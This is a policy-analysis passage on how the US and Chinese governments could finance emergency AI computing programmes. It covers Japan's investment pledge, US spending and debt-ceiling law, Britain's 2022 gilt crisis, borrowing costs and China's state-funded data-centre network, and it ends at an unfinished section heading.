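By far the largest sum available comes from other governments. In July 2025 Japan promised to invest $550 billion in the United States, about 1.7% of US GDP, in return for lower tariffs. Trump can influence where the money goes without asking Congress, because it goes into projects and never enters the Treasury.

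The two governments set out the terms in a memorandum that September. An American committee chaired by the commerce secretary consults Japanese officials and then recommends projects to the president, who can choose among them until January 2029. Japan has 45 working days after each choice to provide the money. If it refuses, the United States may raise tariffs on Japanese goods. The two countries divide each project's cash flow equally until Japan has recovered its investment with interest, after which 90% goes to the United States.

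The eligible industries include semiconductors, energy and AI. In February 2026 the governments named the first three projects, worth $36 billion. About $33 billion was for gas-fired power in Ohio, largely to serve data centres. Choosing the projects took 210 days, and building the plant will take years.

A US president cannot draw at will on the money Japan has promised. Japan's chief negotiator said that only 1% or 2% would be direct investment and that the rest would be loans and guarantees from state-owned lenders, which need projects that can repay them. The tariff threat also has a weaker legal basis since the Supreme Court ruled in February 2026 that the emergency law behind many of Trump's tariffs did not authorise them. His tariffs on cars, which matter most to Japan, rest on a different law, and the ruling left them in place.

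### What stops a president from simply spending

Officials who knowingly break the Antideficiency Act can go to prison for up to two years. Prosecutors have never charged anyone under it, but career staff who sign contracts take it seriously, and suppliers know that an unauthorised contract may not bind the government. The Act's exceptions are narrow. One, dating from 1861, lets the Pentagon buy food, fuel, clothing and medical supplies for troops without an appropriation, but it does not cover chips.

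The second Trump administration has tested these rules. When the government shut down in October 2025, the Pentagon had no appropriation for military pay. Trump told it to use research money, and it identified about $8 billion and paid the troops on 15 October. Critics argued that this broke the rule that appropriations may be spent only on their stated purpose. But few members of Congress wanted to stop soldiers' pay, and no court blocked it. A president could try to redirect money to AI in the same way, though contracts for Nvidia chips would attract much less sympathy than soldiers' pay.

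Most of the other disputes were about refusing to spend. In September 2025 the Supreme Court let the administration withhold $4 billion of foreign aid while a lawsuit continued. Lower courts have been less favourable to the administration. AIP reported that a judge ruled its cuts to environmental grants illegal in June 2026, and in July ordered the Environmental Protection Agency to keep administering the grants. Winning these cases does not give a president money for AI, because cancelling a grant doesn't change what its appropriation is for. The Energy Department, for example, tried to use $1.2 billion of old infrastructure money and failed.

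A determined president could probably find $10 billion to $20 billion in cash within a few months, mostly by transferring funds and redirecting unspent awards. Loans could add several times as much if suitable borrowers came forward. Congress would still have to approve a $100 billion chip purchase.

### Public money for AI companies

On 5 November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said at a *Wall Street Journal* event that a federal guarantee could help finance the company's chips. OpenAI had by then committed to about $1.4 trillion of infrastructure over eight years, with annual revenue of around $20 billion. Friar withdrew the remark within hours. The next day David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, wrote that there would be "no federal bailout for AI". He said that if one of the leading companies failed, others would take its place.

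Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then said that the company neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres. He did favour government support for American chip factories, and suggested that governments might build and own computing capacity themselves. But a week before Friar spoke, OpenAI had asked the White House to extend the 35% tax credit for chip factories to AI data centres. The credit would be worth up to $3.5 billion on a $10 billion data centre. Only Congress could grant it, and it would cost taxpayers far more than most guarantees.

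Loan guarantees would do little for companies that can already borrow. If federal support cut the interest rate on a $10 billion loan from 7% to 5%, the borrower would save $200 million a year, which is unlikely to decide whether it builds. The case for guarantees is much stronger when lenders panic, as they did in March 2020, and the government could then demand better security or a share of the profits. The government's Intel shares were worth about $16 billion by the end of 2025, so taxpayers can gain from such deals.

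Companies that expect a rescue will borrow more beforehand, which makes a crash more likely and more expensive. A government that owns shares in an AI company also loses money if its regulators delay a dangerous model. For both reasons, a fixed limit on lending set before a crisis would be safer than a promise improvised during one. Sacks's refusal to rescue AI companies is the right policy in a boom, but it would be hard to maintain if several large companies failed at once and the military depended on their models.

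Voters would probably dislike such support. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) found in October that 64% of US adults thought so, including majorities of both parties, while 8% thought development was too slow. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if they slowed development. Neither poll asked about loans or guarantees, but few of those people seem likely to support public money for faster development.

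Congress sometimes approves unpopular spending. In September 2008 the Treasury asked for $700 billion to rescue the banks, a plan many voters hated. The House rejected it on 29 September, share prices fell by almost 9% that day, and Congress passed a revised version on 3 October. A president using existing loan programmes would not need such a vote, so public anger would take effect after the money had gone out, at the next election or in the next year's appropriations.

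## Britain's 2022 bond crisis and how much more the United States could borrow

Whatever legal authority an emergency AI programme relied on, the Treasury would have to borrow most of the money, because federal spending already exceeds revenue by about $2 trillion a year. Lenders can't block a programme that Congress has approved, but they can demand higher interest rates. In Britain in 2022, they raised rates so much and so quickly that the government abandoned its plans within a month.

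### How a government borrows

A government borrows by selling bonds. If the US Treasury sells a ten-year bond for $1,000 and promises to pay $50 a year and return the $1,000 at the end, the buyer earns 5% a year, which is the bond's *yield*. The buyer can resell the bond, but investors will pay less for it if they start to fear that inflation will erode the payments, or that the government will sell far more bonds than investors want. Someone who buys the bond for $926 still collects $50 a year and $1,000 at the end, a yield of about 6%.

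A fall in bond prices doesn't change what the Treasury pays on bonds it has already sold. But nobody will lend it new money at 5% when an old bond offers 6%, so its new bonds have to pay the higher rate, including those it sells to repay old ones. About a third of federal debt, or more than $10 trillion, falls due within a year, and the Treasury replaces nearly all of it with new borrowing. Lenders' doubts therefore raise the government's interest costs even if it borrows nothing extra.

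Raising the cash is probably the quickest step in funding an emergency programme. The US Treasury auctions debt every week, and it borrowed about $2.75 trillion between April and June 2020. *After a summer of reorganizing public debt* (Pringle, 2026) put its borrowing in October 2026 at more than $100 billion a week. At that pace, raising the money for the hypothetical $100 billion chip purchase would take about a week.

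### Britain in September and October 2022

On Friday 23 September 2022 Kwasi Kwarteng, who had been Britain's finance minister for 17 days, announced tax cuts of £45 billion a year, about 1.8% of GDP, without explaining how he would pay for them. The government had already promised an energy subsidy that officials expected to cost £60 billion over six months. Kwarteng published no forecast from the Office for Budget Responsibility, the independent body that normally estimates what a budget will do to the debt, although it had offered him one. He had also dismissed the Treasury's most senior official. That Sunday he told the BBC there was "more to come".

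Investors sold British government bonds, known as gilts, and the 30-year yield rose by more than a percentage point in four days. Jon Cunliffe, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, told members of parliament that this was about twice the rise in the panic of March 2020 and more than three times any other rise in two decades (Dunton 2022, *Bank of England chief calls mini-budget fallout ‘unprecedented’*). On 26 September the pound fell to a record low against the dollar. Higher yields usually attract foreign money and strengthen a currency, so the fall in the pound suggested that investors were moving money out of Britain.

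Pension funds then made the fall in gilts much worse. Many British pension schemes owe fixed payments decades into the future, and they had put money into *liability-driven investment* (LDI) funds, which borrow to buy more gilts than the schemes could afford on their own. For example, a fund might hold £300 million of gilts, bought with £100 million from pension schemes and £200 million of loans. If gilt prices fall by 20%, the gilts are worth £240 million and the schemes' stake, after the loans, is down to £40 million. The lenders want the fund to go back to borrowing £2 for each £1 of pension money. Unless the schemes quickly put in more cash, the fund has to sell £120 million of gilts, half of what it has left. Many funds had to sell in the same week, and each sale lowered the price for the others.

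LDI funds sold £36 billion of gilts in three weeks, and three firms accounted for 70% of the sales, according to Central Banking's *BoE paper explores ‘anatomy’ of gilts crisis*. Dealers, the banks that normally buy and resell bonds, did not want to hold so many while prices were falling.

On 28 September the 30-year yield reached 5.1%. The Bank of England announced that it would buy up to £5 billion of long-term gilts a day until 14 October, or up to £65 billion in total, and the yield fell below 4% the same day, according to IFR's *LDI selling forces BoE to intervene in Gilt market*. Cunliffe (2022) told Parliament's Treasury Committee that the Bank had bought gilts before to support the economy, but never to protect financial stability. On 10 October it doubled the daily limit, and the next day it added inflation-linked gilts. It ended up buying £19.3 billion, 30% of the original maximum,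 and had sold all of it at a profit by mid-January 2023.

The purchases gave the LDI funds time to raise cash, as the Bank of England's *Financial stability buy/sell tools* describes, but the tax cuts were still government policy. On 3 October ministers dropped a plan to abolish the top rate of income tax. On 14 October, the last day of the Bank's purchases, Prime Minister Liz Truss dismissed Kwarteng and accepted a rise in company tax that he had cancelled. His successor, Jeremy Hunt, scrapped nearly all the remaining cuts on 17 October, 24 days after they were announced, and the 30-year yield fell by about 0.4 percentage points that day. Truss announced her resignation three days later. By the end of October the yield was close to its level before the tax cuts.

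### Why British yields rose so far

The amount of borrowing explains only a small part of the rise in yields. CBO assumes that each extra percentage point of projected debt to GDP raises long-term US interest rates by 2 basis points, or 0.02 of a percentage point (Schafer 2024, *Revisiting the Relationship Between Debt and Long-Term Interest Rates*). If lenders expected Britain to borrow the full £45 billion every year for five years, plus the £60 billion for energy, projected debt would have risen by about 11 percentage points of GDP. Under CBO's rule, that would have raised yields by 23 basis points, but they rose by more than 100. Lenders may well be more sensitive to British than to American debt, but the gap is large.

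Forced selling explains much more of the fall in gilt prices. Pinter, Siriwardane and Walker (2024), in *Fire sales of safe assets*, used records of individual trades to compare gilts that LDI funds had to sell with the rest of the market. They estimated that the forced sales lowered prices by about 10%, roughly half of the total fall. *What caused the LDI crisis?* (2024), a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, Bank Underground, adds that the share might have been larger if the Bank had not stepped in. The pension schemes as a group had enough money to rescue their funds but couldn't move it in time, partly because a pooled fund had to collect cash from many schemes at once.

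The other half of the fall is still about twice what the debt rule predicts. Some of it had causes other than the budget, since yields were rising in most rich countries and the Bank had confirmed the day before that it would start selling its own gilts. Lost credibility probably accounts for much of the rest. Lenders couldn't tell how much more Kwarteng meant to borrow, and he had bypassed the officials who could have told them. The fall in yields on 17 October supports this, because the Bank had stopped buying by then and the main news was that the government had dropped the tax cuts.

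Yields jumped before Britain had borrowed the money for the tax cuts, because lenders were reacting to an announcement with no clear limit. A frightened president could easily provoke the same reaction by promising to spend whatever it took to catch a rival in AI. Announcing a fixed sum with a published official estimate would carry much less risk. Germany's ten-year yield rose by 0.3 of a percentage point in one day in March 2025, when its leaders agreed to borrow heavily for defence and infrastructure, but no forced selling followed.

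### What the United States owes and what more would cost

The US deficit for fiscal 2026 was $1.99 trillion, the largest in five years, according to BNN Bloomberg's *U.S. fiscal 2026 budget deficit rises to US$1.99 trillion* (2026). The Committee for Responsible Federal Budget's *U.S. Ran a $2 Trillion Deficit Last Year, We Estimate* (2026) puts federal debt held by the public at $32.3 trillion, or 100% of GDP, a ratio the country has exceeded only in 1945 and 1946. Net interest rose 8% in a year to $1.05 trillion, according to Ma's *U.S. debt interest payments hit $3 billion a day* (2026), and now exceeds defence spending.

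The ten-year US Treasury yield rose from 3.96% on 27 February 2026, the day before the Iran war began, to 5.31% on 5 October, according to Morningstar's *10-Year Treasury Yield Falls to 4.845%* (2026). The 30-year yield passed 5.61% in late September, its highest since 2002. The Straits Times' *US 30-year treasury yield rises to highest level since 2002* (2026) attributed the latest increase to worries about inflation and heavy borrowing by companies. By 3 December the ten-year yield was 5.07% and the 30-year 5.42%, according to Yicai's *美债价格在非农前夜冲高回落* (2026).

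CBO's rule gives a first estimate of what extra borrowing for AI would cost. Under this rule, borrowing 1% of GDP, or $323 billion, raises interest rates by 2 basis points. Once the Treasury has refinanced all its existing debt at the higher rate, it pays about $6.5 billion a year more on that debt, which is 2% of the $323 billion. So for every $100 it borrows at 5%, the Treasury pays $5 a year in interest on the new debt and eventually another $2 a year on its existing debt.

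| Extra borrowing in one year | Share of GDP | Rise in rates | Yearly interest on the new debt | Extra yearly interest on existing debt | Total per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $250 billion | 0.8% | 1.5 basis points | $13 billion | $5 billion | $18 billion |
| $1 trillion | 3.1% | 6 basis points | $51 billion | $20 billion | $71 billion |
| $3 trillion | 9.3% | 19 basis points | $156 billion | $60 billion | $216 billion |

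Borrowing $250 billion, about the yearly cost of an Apollo-sized programme, would increase the current interest bill by less than 2%. Borrowing $3 trillion would increase it by about a fifth, but would still raise rates by much less than the 135 basis points that the ten-year yield rose in just over seven months in 2026. By CBO's rule, a rise that large would require extra debt of more than 67% of GDP. Inflation and the Federal Reserve's decisions usually affect yields far more than any single programme does.

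An AI programme would probably last for several years, and lenders would raise rates as soon as they expected the later borrowing. Five years at $1 trillion a year would increase the debt by about 15% of today's GDP and raise long-term rates by 31 basis points.

Several economists think CBO's figure is too low. In *Interest Rate Effects of Federal Debt*, Plante, Richter and Zubairy used data from 1976 to 2025 to estimate that interest rates rise 3 basis points for each percentage point increase in debt as a share of GDP. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, argues that most recent estimates are around 4 basis points. At 4 basis points, borrowing another $1 trillion would raise rates by 12 basis points and cost about $91 billion a year.

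Cotton, in *Debt, Deficits, and Interest Rates*, measured how bond prices moved right after unexpected news about the deficit. A surprise increase in the deficit of 1% of GDP raised the ten-year rate by 8.1 basis points. This method is a good way to separate the effect of borrowing from that of recessions, when deficits grow but interest rates usually fall. The estimate may overstate the effect of a one-year programme, because bad news about one deficit often makes lenders expect more of them, though they might expect the same after an AI emergency. On Cotton's figure, a surprise $3 trillion would raise rates by 75 basis points and eventually cost about $415 billion a year.

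### When the simple rule could fail

These estimates all rely mostly on years when debt changed by a few percent of GDP and investors had time to adjust. They also assume that each extra trillion has the same effect as the one before. They may therefore not apply to a sudden, very large sale of bonds.

Dealers have limited room on their balance sheets, as the panic of March 2020 showed. Investors who needed cash tried to sell Treasury bonds all at once, and dealers couldn't buy them all. The ten-year yield rose by about 0.6 percentage points in nine days, although frightened investors normally buy Treasury bonds. The sellers included hedge funds that had borrowed heavily to hold bonds, much as the British LDI funds did. Hedge funds still do this on a large scale. If the Treasury announced $3 trillion of extra borrowing, prices might fall far enough to force some of these funds to sell, and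 yields would then rise well beyond anything in the table.

Other facts suggest the United States could borrow more than the rule implies. Central banks, companies and investors around the world hold dollars as a reserve, and in most crises they buy more Treasury bonds. Britain has no such reliable demand for gilts. In fiscal 2020 federal debt held by the public increased by $4.2 trillion, or about 20% of GDP, and long-term yields fell.

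The Federal Reserve was a big part of the reason. It bought about $1.7 trillion of Treasury bonds between March and June 2020. It pays for bonds by crediting banks' accounts, and it pays those banks a short-term interest rate on the balances. When it buys a ten-year bond, the public sector as a whole swaps ten-year borrowing for overnight borrowing. This swap cost almost nothing in 2020, when the short-term rate was close to zero and millions of people were out of work.

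The Federal Reserve would find it much harder in late 2026 to justify buying bonds to make an AI programme cheaper. Investors had fully priced in another rate rise on 9 December, according to Morningstar's *U.S. Treasury Yields Rise Amid Wall Street Optimism, Fed Rate Hike Expectations* (2026). A central bank fighting inflation can still buy bonds for a few weeks to stop a fire sale, as the Bank of England did. But if the Federal Reserve bought trillions of dollars of bonds to fund the programme more cheaply, it would add to the inflation it was raising rates to control.

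Governments have accepted that cost in a major war. During the Second World War, the Federal Reserve kept long-term yields at or below 2.5% while the government ran deficits of more than 20% of GDP for three years in a row, though the debt had started at less than half of GDP. Officials also rationed goods and controlled prices. In peacetime, China can act more directly by telling its state-owned banks to lend.

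The United States cannot always rely on the dollar either. After President Trump announced sweeping tariffs on 2 April 2025, Treasury prices and the dollar both fell, as gilts and the pound had in 2022. A week later he suspended many of the tariffs, partly because of the bond market.

On this evidence, $250 billion is well within US fiscal capacity, and a single year at $1 trillion probably is too. Borrowing the $800 billion needed to match private data-centre investment in 2026 would raise interest rates by 5 basis points under CBO's rule and 20 under Cotton's. For $3 trillion, the two estimates are too far apart to be much use. Since 1945, the United States has borrowed on that scale only in a slump, with the central bank buying bonds heavily. An AI programme would also struggle to spend $3 trillion within a year, since that is nearly four times private data-centre investment.

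### The debt ceiling

US law also limits how much the Treasury may borrow, however willing lenders are. Congress caps total federal debt, currently at $41.1 trillion. The cap covers both debt held by the public and several trillion dollars that the government owes to its own funds, such as Social Security. Debt under the cap had reached $40.62 trillion and was growing by $8 billion a day, according to Pringle (2026), in *Congress now has 10 days to avoid the fourth shutdown*. That left about $480 billion, or 60 days of borrowing at that rate.

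*US Will Hit Debt Limit Again in Early 2027* (Rainey, 2026) reports that the Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, expected the Treasury to reach the debt limit in February or March 2027. The Treasury can then keep paying its bills through "extraordinary measures", such as delaying payments into government retirement funds. The think tank thought these would last six to nine months and run out around October. After that, the Treasury could spend only the money that came in. *The U.S. will hit its debt limit sooner than expected* (Ma, 2026) reports that Bank of America's analysts also expected the Treasury to reach the limit as early as February, and warned that the final deadline could fall close to Congress's summer recess.

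An appropriation does not raise the debt limit. If Congress voted $1 trillion for AI in December 2026, agencies could legally sign contracts for all of it, but the Treasury could not borrow enough to pay for them. Even $100 billion, paid at once, would cause the Treasury to reach the limit about 12 days sooner. Suppliers would probably still sign, because Congress has always raised or suspended the limit before the money ran out, but some might ask for larger deposits.

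Congress can raise the debt limit in the same law that funds the programme. The 2008 law that authorised the $700 billion bank rescue also raised the limit by $700 billion. In March 2020 Congress didn't have to consider the limit, because an earlier law had suspended it until the following year. An AI emergency in mid-2027 would come at a much worse time. Republicans raised the limit by $5 trillion in 2025 without needing Democratic votes, which they could not do again after losing Congress. Each party could then demand concessions both for approving the AI money and for raising the limit.

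### Could AI pay for its own debt?

Some of the people most optimistic about AI would say these sums don't matter, because the technology will make the country rich enough to repay them easily. The required growth is modest. By CBO's rule, borrowing $1 trillion costs about $71 billion a year in interest. The federal government collects 16.7% of GDP in revenue, so it would cover the interest if the programme permanently raised GDP by $423 billion, or 1.3%. Many forecasts of advanced AI imply far more growth than that within a few years.

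The government can count only the growth its own programme causes. If private firms would have built the same systems a year later, taxpayers have paid for only one year of extra growth. Revenue may also rise more slowly than GDP, because the government taxes wages more heavily than profits and companies can deduct the cost of much of their new equipment straight away. The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget found that corporate tax revenue was significantly lower in fiscal 2026, a year of very high AI investment.

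Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish raised a deeper problem in *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save now and more reason to borrow. If many people expect this, lenders become scarce and real interest rates (rates after inflation) go up. Economists often write the relationship as

real interest rate = impatience + *γ* × expected growth

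where *γ* measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value to people as they get richer. With impatience at 1% and *γ* at 1, expected growth of 2% gives a real rate of 3%, and expected growth of 5% gives 6%. The three also pointed out that people who expect AI to kill everyone have little reason to save either, so real rates should rise in both cases. They took the low rates of early 2023 as evidence that investors did not expect such powerful AI soon.

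The effect on the government depends on timing, because interest rates rise when people expect growth, while tax revenue rises only when the growth arrives. Suppose investors become convinced that growth will soon increase from 2% to 5%, and all interest rates rise by three percentage points. Refinancing the third of the debt that falls due within a year would then cost the Treasury about $320 billion a year more, over four times the cost of borrowing $1 trillion for AI. Once it had refinanced all its debt, the extra cost would be about $970 billion a year. If growth reached 5% immediately, the extra revenue would be about $160 billion after one year and would take roughly five years to catch up with the extra interest. After that the government would be better off, provided it had not increased its other spending. If the growth came three years late, the government would have to borrow hundreds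 of billions of dollars in the meantime, at the higher rates.

Real rates have risen since Chow, Halperin and Mazlish first made the argument. The yield on ten-year inflation-protected Treasury bonds averaged about 1.3% in January 2023, and Yicai put it at 2.93% on 3 December 2026. Yields may have risen because investors are starting to expect faster growth from AI. But the Federal Reserve's rate rises, large deficits and corporate borrowing would also have raised real yields, so the increase is weak evidence about what investors think of AI.

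### Borrowing from the same lenders

AI companies are now large borrowers. Rhodium Group counted $163 billion of net debt for five of them in the first half of 2026. That is an annual rate of $326 billion, which is more than the $250 billion example and about a sixth of the federal deficit. Much of this money comes from the pension funds, insurers and foreign investors that also buy Treasury bonds.

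Extra federal borrowing would make private AI investment somewhat more expensive. Cotton found that companies' borrowing costs respond to unexpected changes in the deficit about as much as the government's do. Even an unexpected $3 trillion of borrowing would raise companies' rates by only about 0.75 percentage points, which is unlikely to stop many data centres from being built.

Total borrowing by the government and companies might also grow by less than the size of the federal programme. If the government bought chips that Microsoft or Google had been planning to buy, those companies would spend less and could borrow less. The programme would strain the bond market most if it added to the country's total investment in AI, as its supporters would want.

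A sudden loss of confidence would do more damage than a gradual rise in rates. In the week after Kwarteng's announcement, British banks withdrew hundreds of mortgage offers because they did not know what interest rate to charge. If American lenders stopped making new loans for even a few weeks, some big AI companies that are already short of cash would have to delay data centres the government was counting on.

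## China's plan for a two-trillion-yuan national computing network

China's leaders have fewer people to persuade than a US president does. The Communist Party settles the budget before the legislature votes on it, and state-owned banks buy a large share of the government's bonds. Bloomberg's *China preparing US$295 bil plan to fund nationwide AI buildout* reported on 9 June 2026 that officials were preparing to spend around 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) over five years on a national network of data centres for AI. Six months later the government had made the network a national priority but had not publicly committed a sum of central money to it.

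### The reported plan

According to Bloomberg's unnamed sources, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's main planning agency, was drafting the plan with other agencies. State firms such as China Mobile and China Telecom would run most of the data centres and connect them into one network by 2028. Huawei and other Chinese suppliers would provide at least 80% of the technology, including the AI chips. The money would come mainly from government bonds and state investment funds, and the rest from bank loans and private capital.

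The 2 trillion yuan did not include spending by private companies such as Alibaba and Tencent. Adding the planned work on the power grid would bring the total to at least 5 trillion yuan. The sources also told Bloomberg that the discussions were at an early stage and the details could change.

Trivium China, a research firm that follows Chinese policy, pointed out in *China's USD 295 billion AI buildout is old news* (2026) that officials had given the same total in January 2025. The NDRC and two other agencies had just issued guidelines for national data infrastructure, and officials projected that building it would bring about 2 trillion yuan of investment over five years. Trivium also noted that this was only about $60 billion a year, which it called "peanuts" compared with the $760 billion that the big American cloud companies were going to invest in 2026.

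Trivium is right about the number, but the January 2025 figure was a projection of investment from all sources, whereas Bloomberg described a mostly state-funded programme, which would have been new. The dollar comparison makes the plan look somewhat smaller than it is, because labour, components and construction cost less in China. But Chinese costs would have to be less than a tenth of American ones for $60 billion to buy as much as $760 billion.

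### What the government has approved since

The computing network is one of "six networks" that the government wants to build by 2030. The others are for water, electricity, telecommunications, underground pipes and logistics. The NDRC introduced the phrase in March 2026, and the Politburo, the Party's senior leadership, endorsed the programme in April and again in July, according to Wang's (2026) article in the business magazine Caijing, *7万亿建“六张网”，钱从何来？* ("7 trillion to build 'six networks': where will the money come from?").

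Officials have since described the funding very differently from Bloomberg's sources. China Daily's *China to accelerate construction of computing power network* (2026) reported that on 18 June, nine days after the Bloomberg story, an NDRC spokesperson said market forces would play the decisive role in building the network. On 31 July another spokesperson cited an estimate by unnamed institutions of 4 trillion yuan in new direct investment in the network between 2026 and 2030, which he said left enormous room for private investors. Liu's *十五五”算力网建设将新增直接投资4万亿元* (2026) reported that the NDRC was still preparing a detailed plan for each of the six networks.

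The State Council, China's cabinet, discussed the network on 11 September. Xinhua's *Chinese premier chairs State Council executive meeting* (2026) reports a call for better use of market mechanisms but mentions no sum. According to the Chinese summary of the meeting, ministers "studied" the computing network, among other subjects, but "approved" a regulation on charitable foundations. In October a Party commission included the network in a five-year plan for information technology, and Yicai's report on the plan also mentions no sum. In November the State Council asked for faster work on all six networks.

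China has therefore approved the network as a policy, but it did not approve 2 trillion yuan of central spending in any of these announcements, and some of them suggest that the government doesn't intend to spend it. Wu Yaping, a researcher at an NDRC institute, told National Business Daily in November that companies should in principle pay for computing and bear the risk, because they can charge customers for it. He thought the government should pay for things like flood defences, which earn no revenue.

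Both totals could be correct, since the official estimate of 4 trillion yuan includes the private companies that Bloomberg's figure left out. But the official estimate seems low. It comes to 800 billion yuan a year, and Rhodium Group's survey of Chinese AI companies found that they already expected to invest more than that in 2026.

Construction is well behind the announcements. The consultancy CINNO, which Wang cites, counted 729 billion yuan of investment in AI data-centre projects in the third quarter of 2026. Projects still in planning or preparation made up 72% of the total, and their value had doubled in a year. Projects under construction made up 13%, and their value had risen only 3%.

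### How China authorises central spending

Each December the Party's leaders hold an economic conference that sets the outline of the next year's budget, including roughly how much to borrow. The State Council then has the finance ministry draft the budget. The National People's Congress (NPC), the national legislature, votes on it in March, at a session that lasts about a week. The NPC has nearly 3,000 deputies and has never rejected a budget.

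The budget year starts on 1 January, more than two months before this vote. Until March, ministries mostly continue what they were doing the year before. After the vote, the finance ministry has 30 days to distribute general grants to the provinces and 90 days for grants with a specific purpose.

The government can also ask for more money during the year from the NPC's Standing Committee, which has about 170 members, normally meets every two months and can revise the budget between the March sessions. Under the budget law, the government needs the committee's consent to raise total spending or borrow more than the NPC allowed. The committee can meet sooner when the leadership wants it to, as in July 2023, when it met at a day's notice to replace the foreign minister.

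The Party could legally authorise an emergency AI budget within days, but deciding what to ask for would probably take much longer, as it did in 2023.

### The extra trillion yuan of October 2023

At the end of July 2023, Typhoon Doksuri caused severe floods in Beijing and the surrounding province of Hebei. The Party's top leaders met on 17 August to discuss relief and rebuilding. On 24 October, the last day of a regular five-day session, the national legislature's Standing Committee approved another 1 trillion yuan of government bonds to repair flood damage and prevent future disasters. This raised the year's official deficit from 3% of GDP to about 3.8%. China rarely changes its budget during the year, though it had done so after the 2008 Sichuan earthquake.

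The time to authority was 84 days, counted from 1 August, when the rain was easing. The legislature took at most five of those days. Officials spent the rest assessing the damage, choosing a sum and agreeing that the central government should borrow it rather than the provinces.

Getting the money to projects took longer. By mid-December, 136 days after the floods, the finance ministry had distributed the first 238 billion yuan to local governments. Planners finished choosing about 15,000 projects in February 2024 and told local officials to start work on all of them by the end of June, eight months after the vote. Many contractors would have signed before then, but the first large contracts have no single date.

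The bonds were probably a response to that summer's weak economy as well as the floods. Many economists were already asking for more government spending. If the slowdown was the real trigger, the government took longer than 84 days to respond.

The US Congress acted faster in September 2001 (seven days) and with the CARES Act (67 days). But the Chinese government did not risk losing a vote, as the White House did with its Iran war request. Party officials may debate a request privately for months, but once the leaders agree, the money is certain.

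An order for computing could also move faster than flood repairs, because officials could give the money to three state telecom companies that already run data centres instead of choosing among thousands of local projects. China Telecom alone has more than 900 data centres, with nearly 8 gigawatts of power capacity, according to Yicai.

### Special treasury bonds

Ordinary government bonds pay for the general deficit. China also sells *special treasury bonds*, which raise money for named purposes and do not count towards the headline deficit. The government still has to repay them, so the headline deficit understates its borrowing. "Ultra-long" special bonds usually run for more than ten years. Yicai Global's *China Finishes Issuing USD194.4 Billion of Ultra-Long Special Treasury Bonds for 2026* (2026) puts sales of these at 1 trillion yuan in 2024 and 1.3 trillion in both 2025 and 2026.

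The government proposed the 2026 total in its annual report to the NPC in March. The finance ministry then sold the bonds in instalments and finished on 16 October with a sale of 20 billion yuan. Xinhua's *China raises 1.3 trillion yuan via ultra-long special treasury bonds issuance* (2026) gives the division:

| Use of the 2026 bonds | Billion yuan | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Major national strategies and security in key areas | 800 | 62% |
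| Subsidies for trading in old cars, appliances and electronics | 250 | 19% |
| New equipment for businesses | 200 | 15% |
| A fund to support domestic demand | 50 | 4% |

Selling over seven months suited the ministry, but it can sell bonds much faster. In 2020 it sold 1 trillion yuan of special bonds for the pandemic in about six weeks, finishing 63 days after the NPC approved the budget.

The 800 billion yuan went to 1,417 projects. Yicai Global lists scientific innovation, water projects, underground pipes, transport and universities among the areas funded. Some of the science money may have paid for computing, but the published breakdown does not list computing separately.

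If the government paid for the whole 2-trillion-yuan network with these bonds, it would need about 400 billion yuan a year, or 31% of the 2026 sales. If it kept total sales at 1.3 trillion, computing would take half of the 800 billion for national strategies, and officials would have to postpone many pipe and reservoir projects. If it sold more bonds instead, total sales would rise to 1.7 trillion.

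Ten times as much would be 4 trillion yuan a year, or about $590 billion. The official deficit for 2026 is around 4% of GDP, or 5.9 trillion yuan, which implies a GDP of about 147 trillion yuan.

| Yearly sum | Billion yuan | Compared with 2026 special bonds | Compared with the official deficit | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The reported plan | 400 | 31% | 7% | 0.3% |
| The official estimate of investment from all sources | 800 | 62% | 14% | 0.5% |
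| Ten times the reported plan | 4,000 | 308% | 68% | 2.7% |

China could easily afford the reported plan. A plan ten times the size would take about the same share of Chinese GDP as matching all of 2026's private data-centre investment would take of American GDP. China could probably borrow that much for a year or two, because capital controls keep most savings in the country and the state can press its banks to buy the bonds. But the official deficit excludes special bonds and local governments' project bonds. With those included, official borrowing for 2026 was already about 12 trillion yuan, or 8% of GDP, and the larger plan would add a third to that.

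Jeremy Zook, who rates China's government debt at Fitch, told Wang that the government has less room to spend than it had during its 2008 stimulus. He also said that after so many years of building, each yuan spent on infrastructure now produces less growth. Provinces and cities are also heavily in debt, and in November 2024 the Standing Committee let them borrow an extra 6 trillion yuan to replace hidden debts.

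### State investment funds

Bloomberg's sources also expected money from state investment funds, which buy shares in companies that the government wants to support. The size officials announce for such a fund is usually a target. The money comes in over many years, and some of it may never arrive.

Suppose ministries, state banks and several cities promise 100 billion yuan to a data-centre fund and pay in 20 billion at the start. The fund's managers examine projects and spend 3 billion on new shares in one company, which can then borrow perhaps 7 billion more from banks. When most of the first 20 billion is spent, the managers ask the investors for the next instalment. After a year, the fund might have invested 10 billion of the 100 billion yuan promised.

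In May 2024 the government set up the third phase of China's largest chip fund, the China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund (known as the Big Fund), with 344 billion yuan of registered capital. The finance ministry promised 60 billion, and six big state banks promised 114 billion between them. The banks told their shareholders that they expected to pay the money within ten years. If every investor paid evenly over that period, the fund would receive about 34 billion yuan a year, less than a tenth of what the computing network would need. A separate national AI fund, set up in January 2025, has about 60 billion yuan of capital.

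Government funds across China have raised far less money than they planned to. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology counted 1,741 such funds by early 2020, with a combined target of 11 trillion yuan. They had raised 4.8 trillion, or 43%. Some of that was money one state fund had put into another, so less than 4.8 trillion was available for companies.

In an emergency the leadership could tell state banks to pay in their whole share at once. That would provide cash within weeks, but managers would still have to find companies worth investing in. Spending quickly through these funds has gone badly before. In 2022 investigators detained the Big Fund's general manager and several colleagues for suspected corruption, after some state-backed chip projects failed.

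State lenders can be quicker. In September 2026 policy banks began using a new funding scheme to provide start-up capital for AI projects. A manager at one of the banks told China Central Television that the first money had gone out within 15 working days. The sums are modest so far. One data-centre company in Hebei received 113 million yuan, but it said the basic construction of a single 50-megawatt building costs 500 million.

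### What Chinese companies are spending

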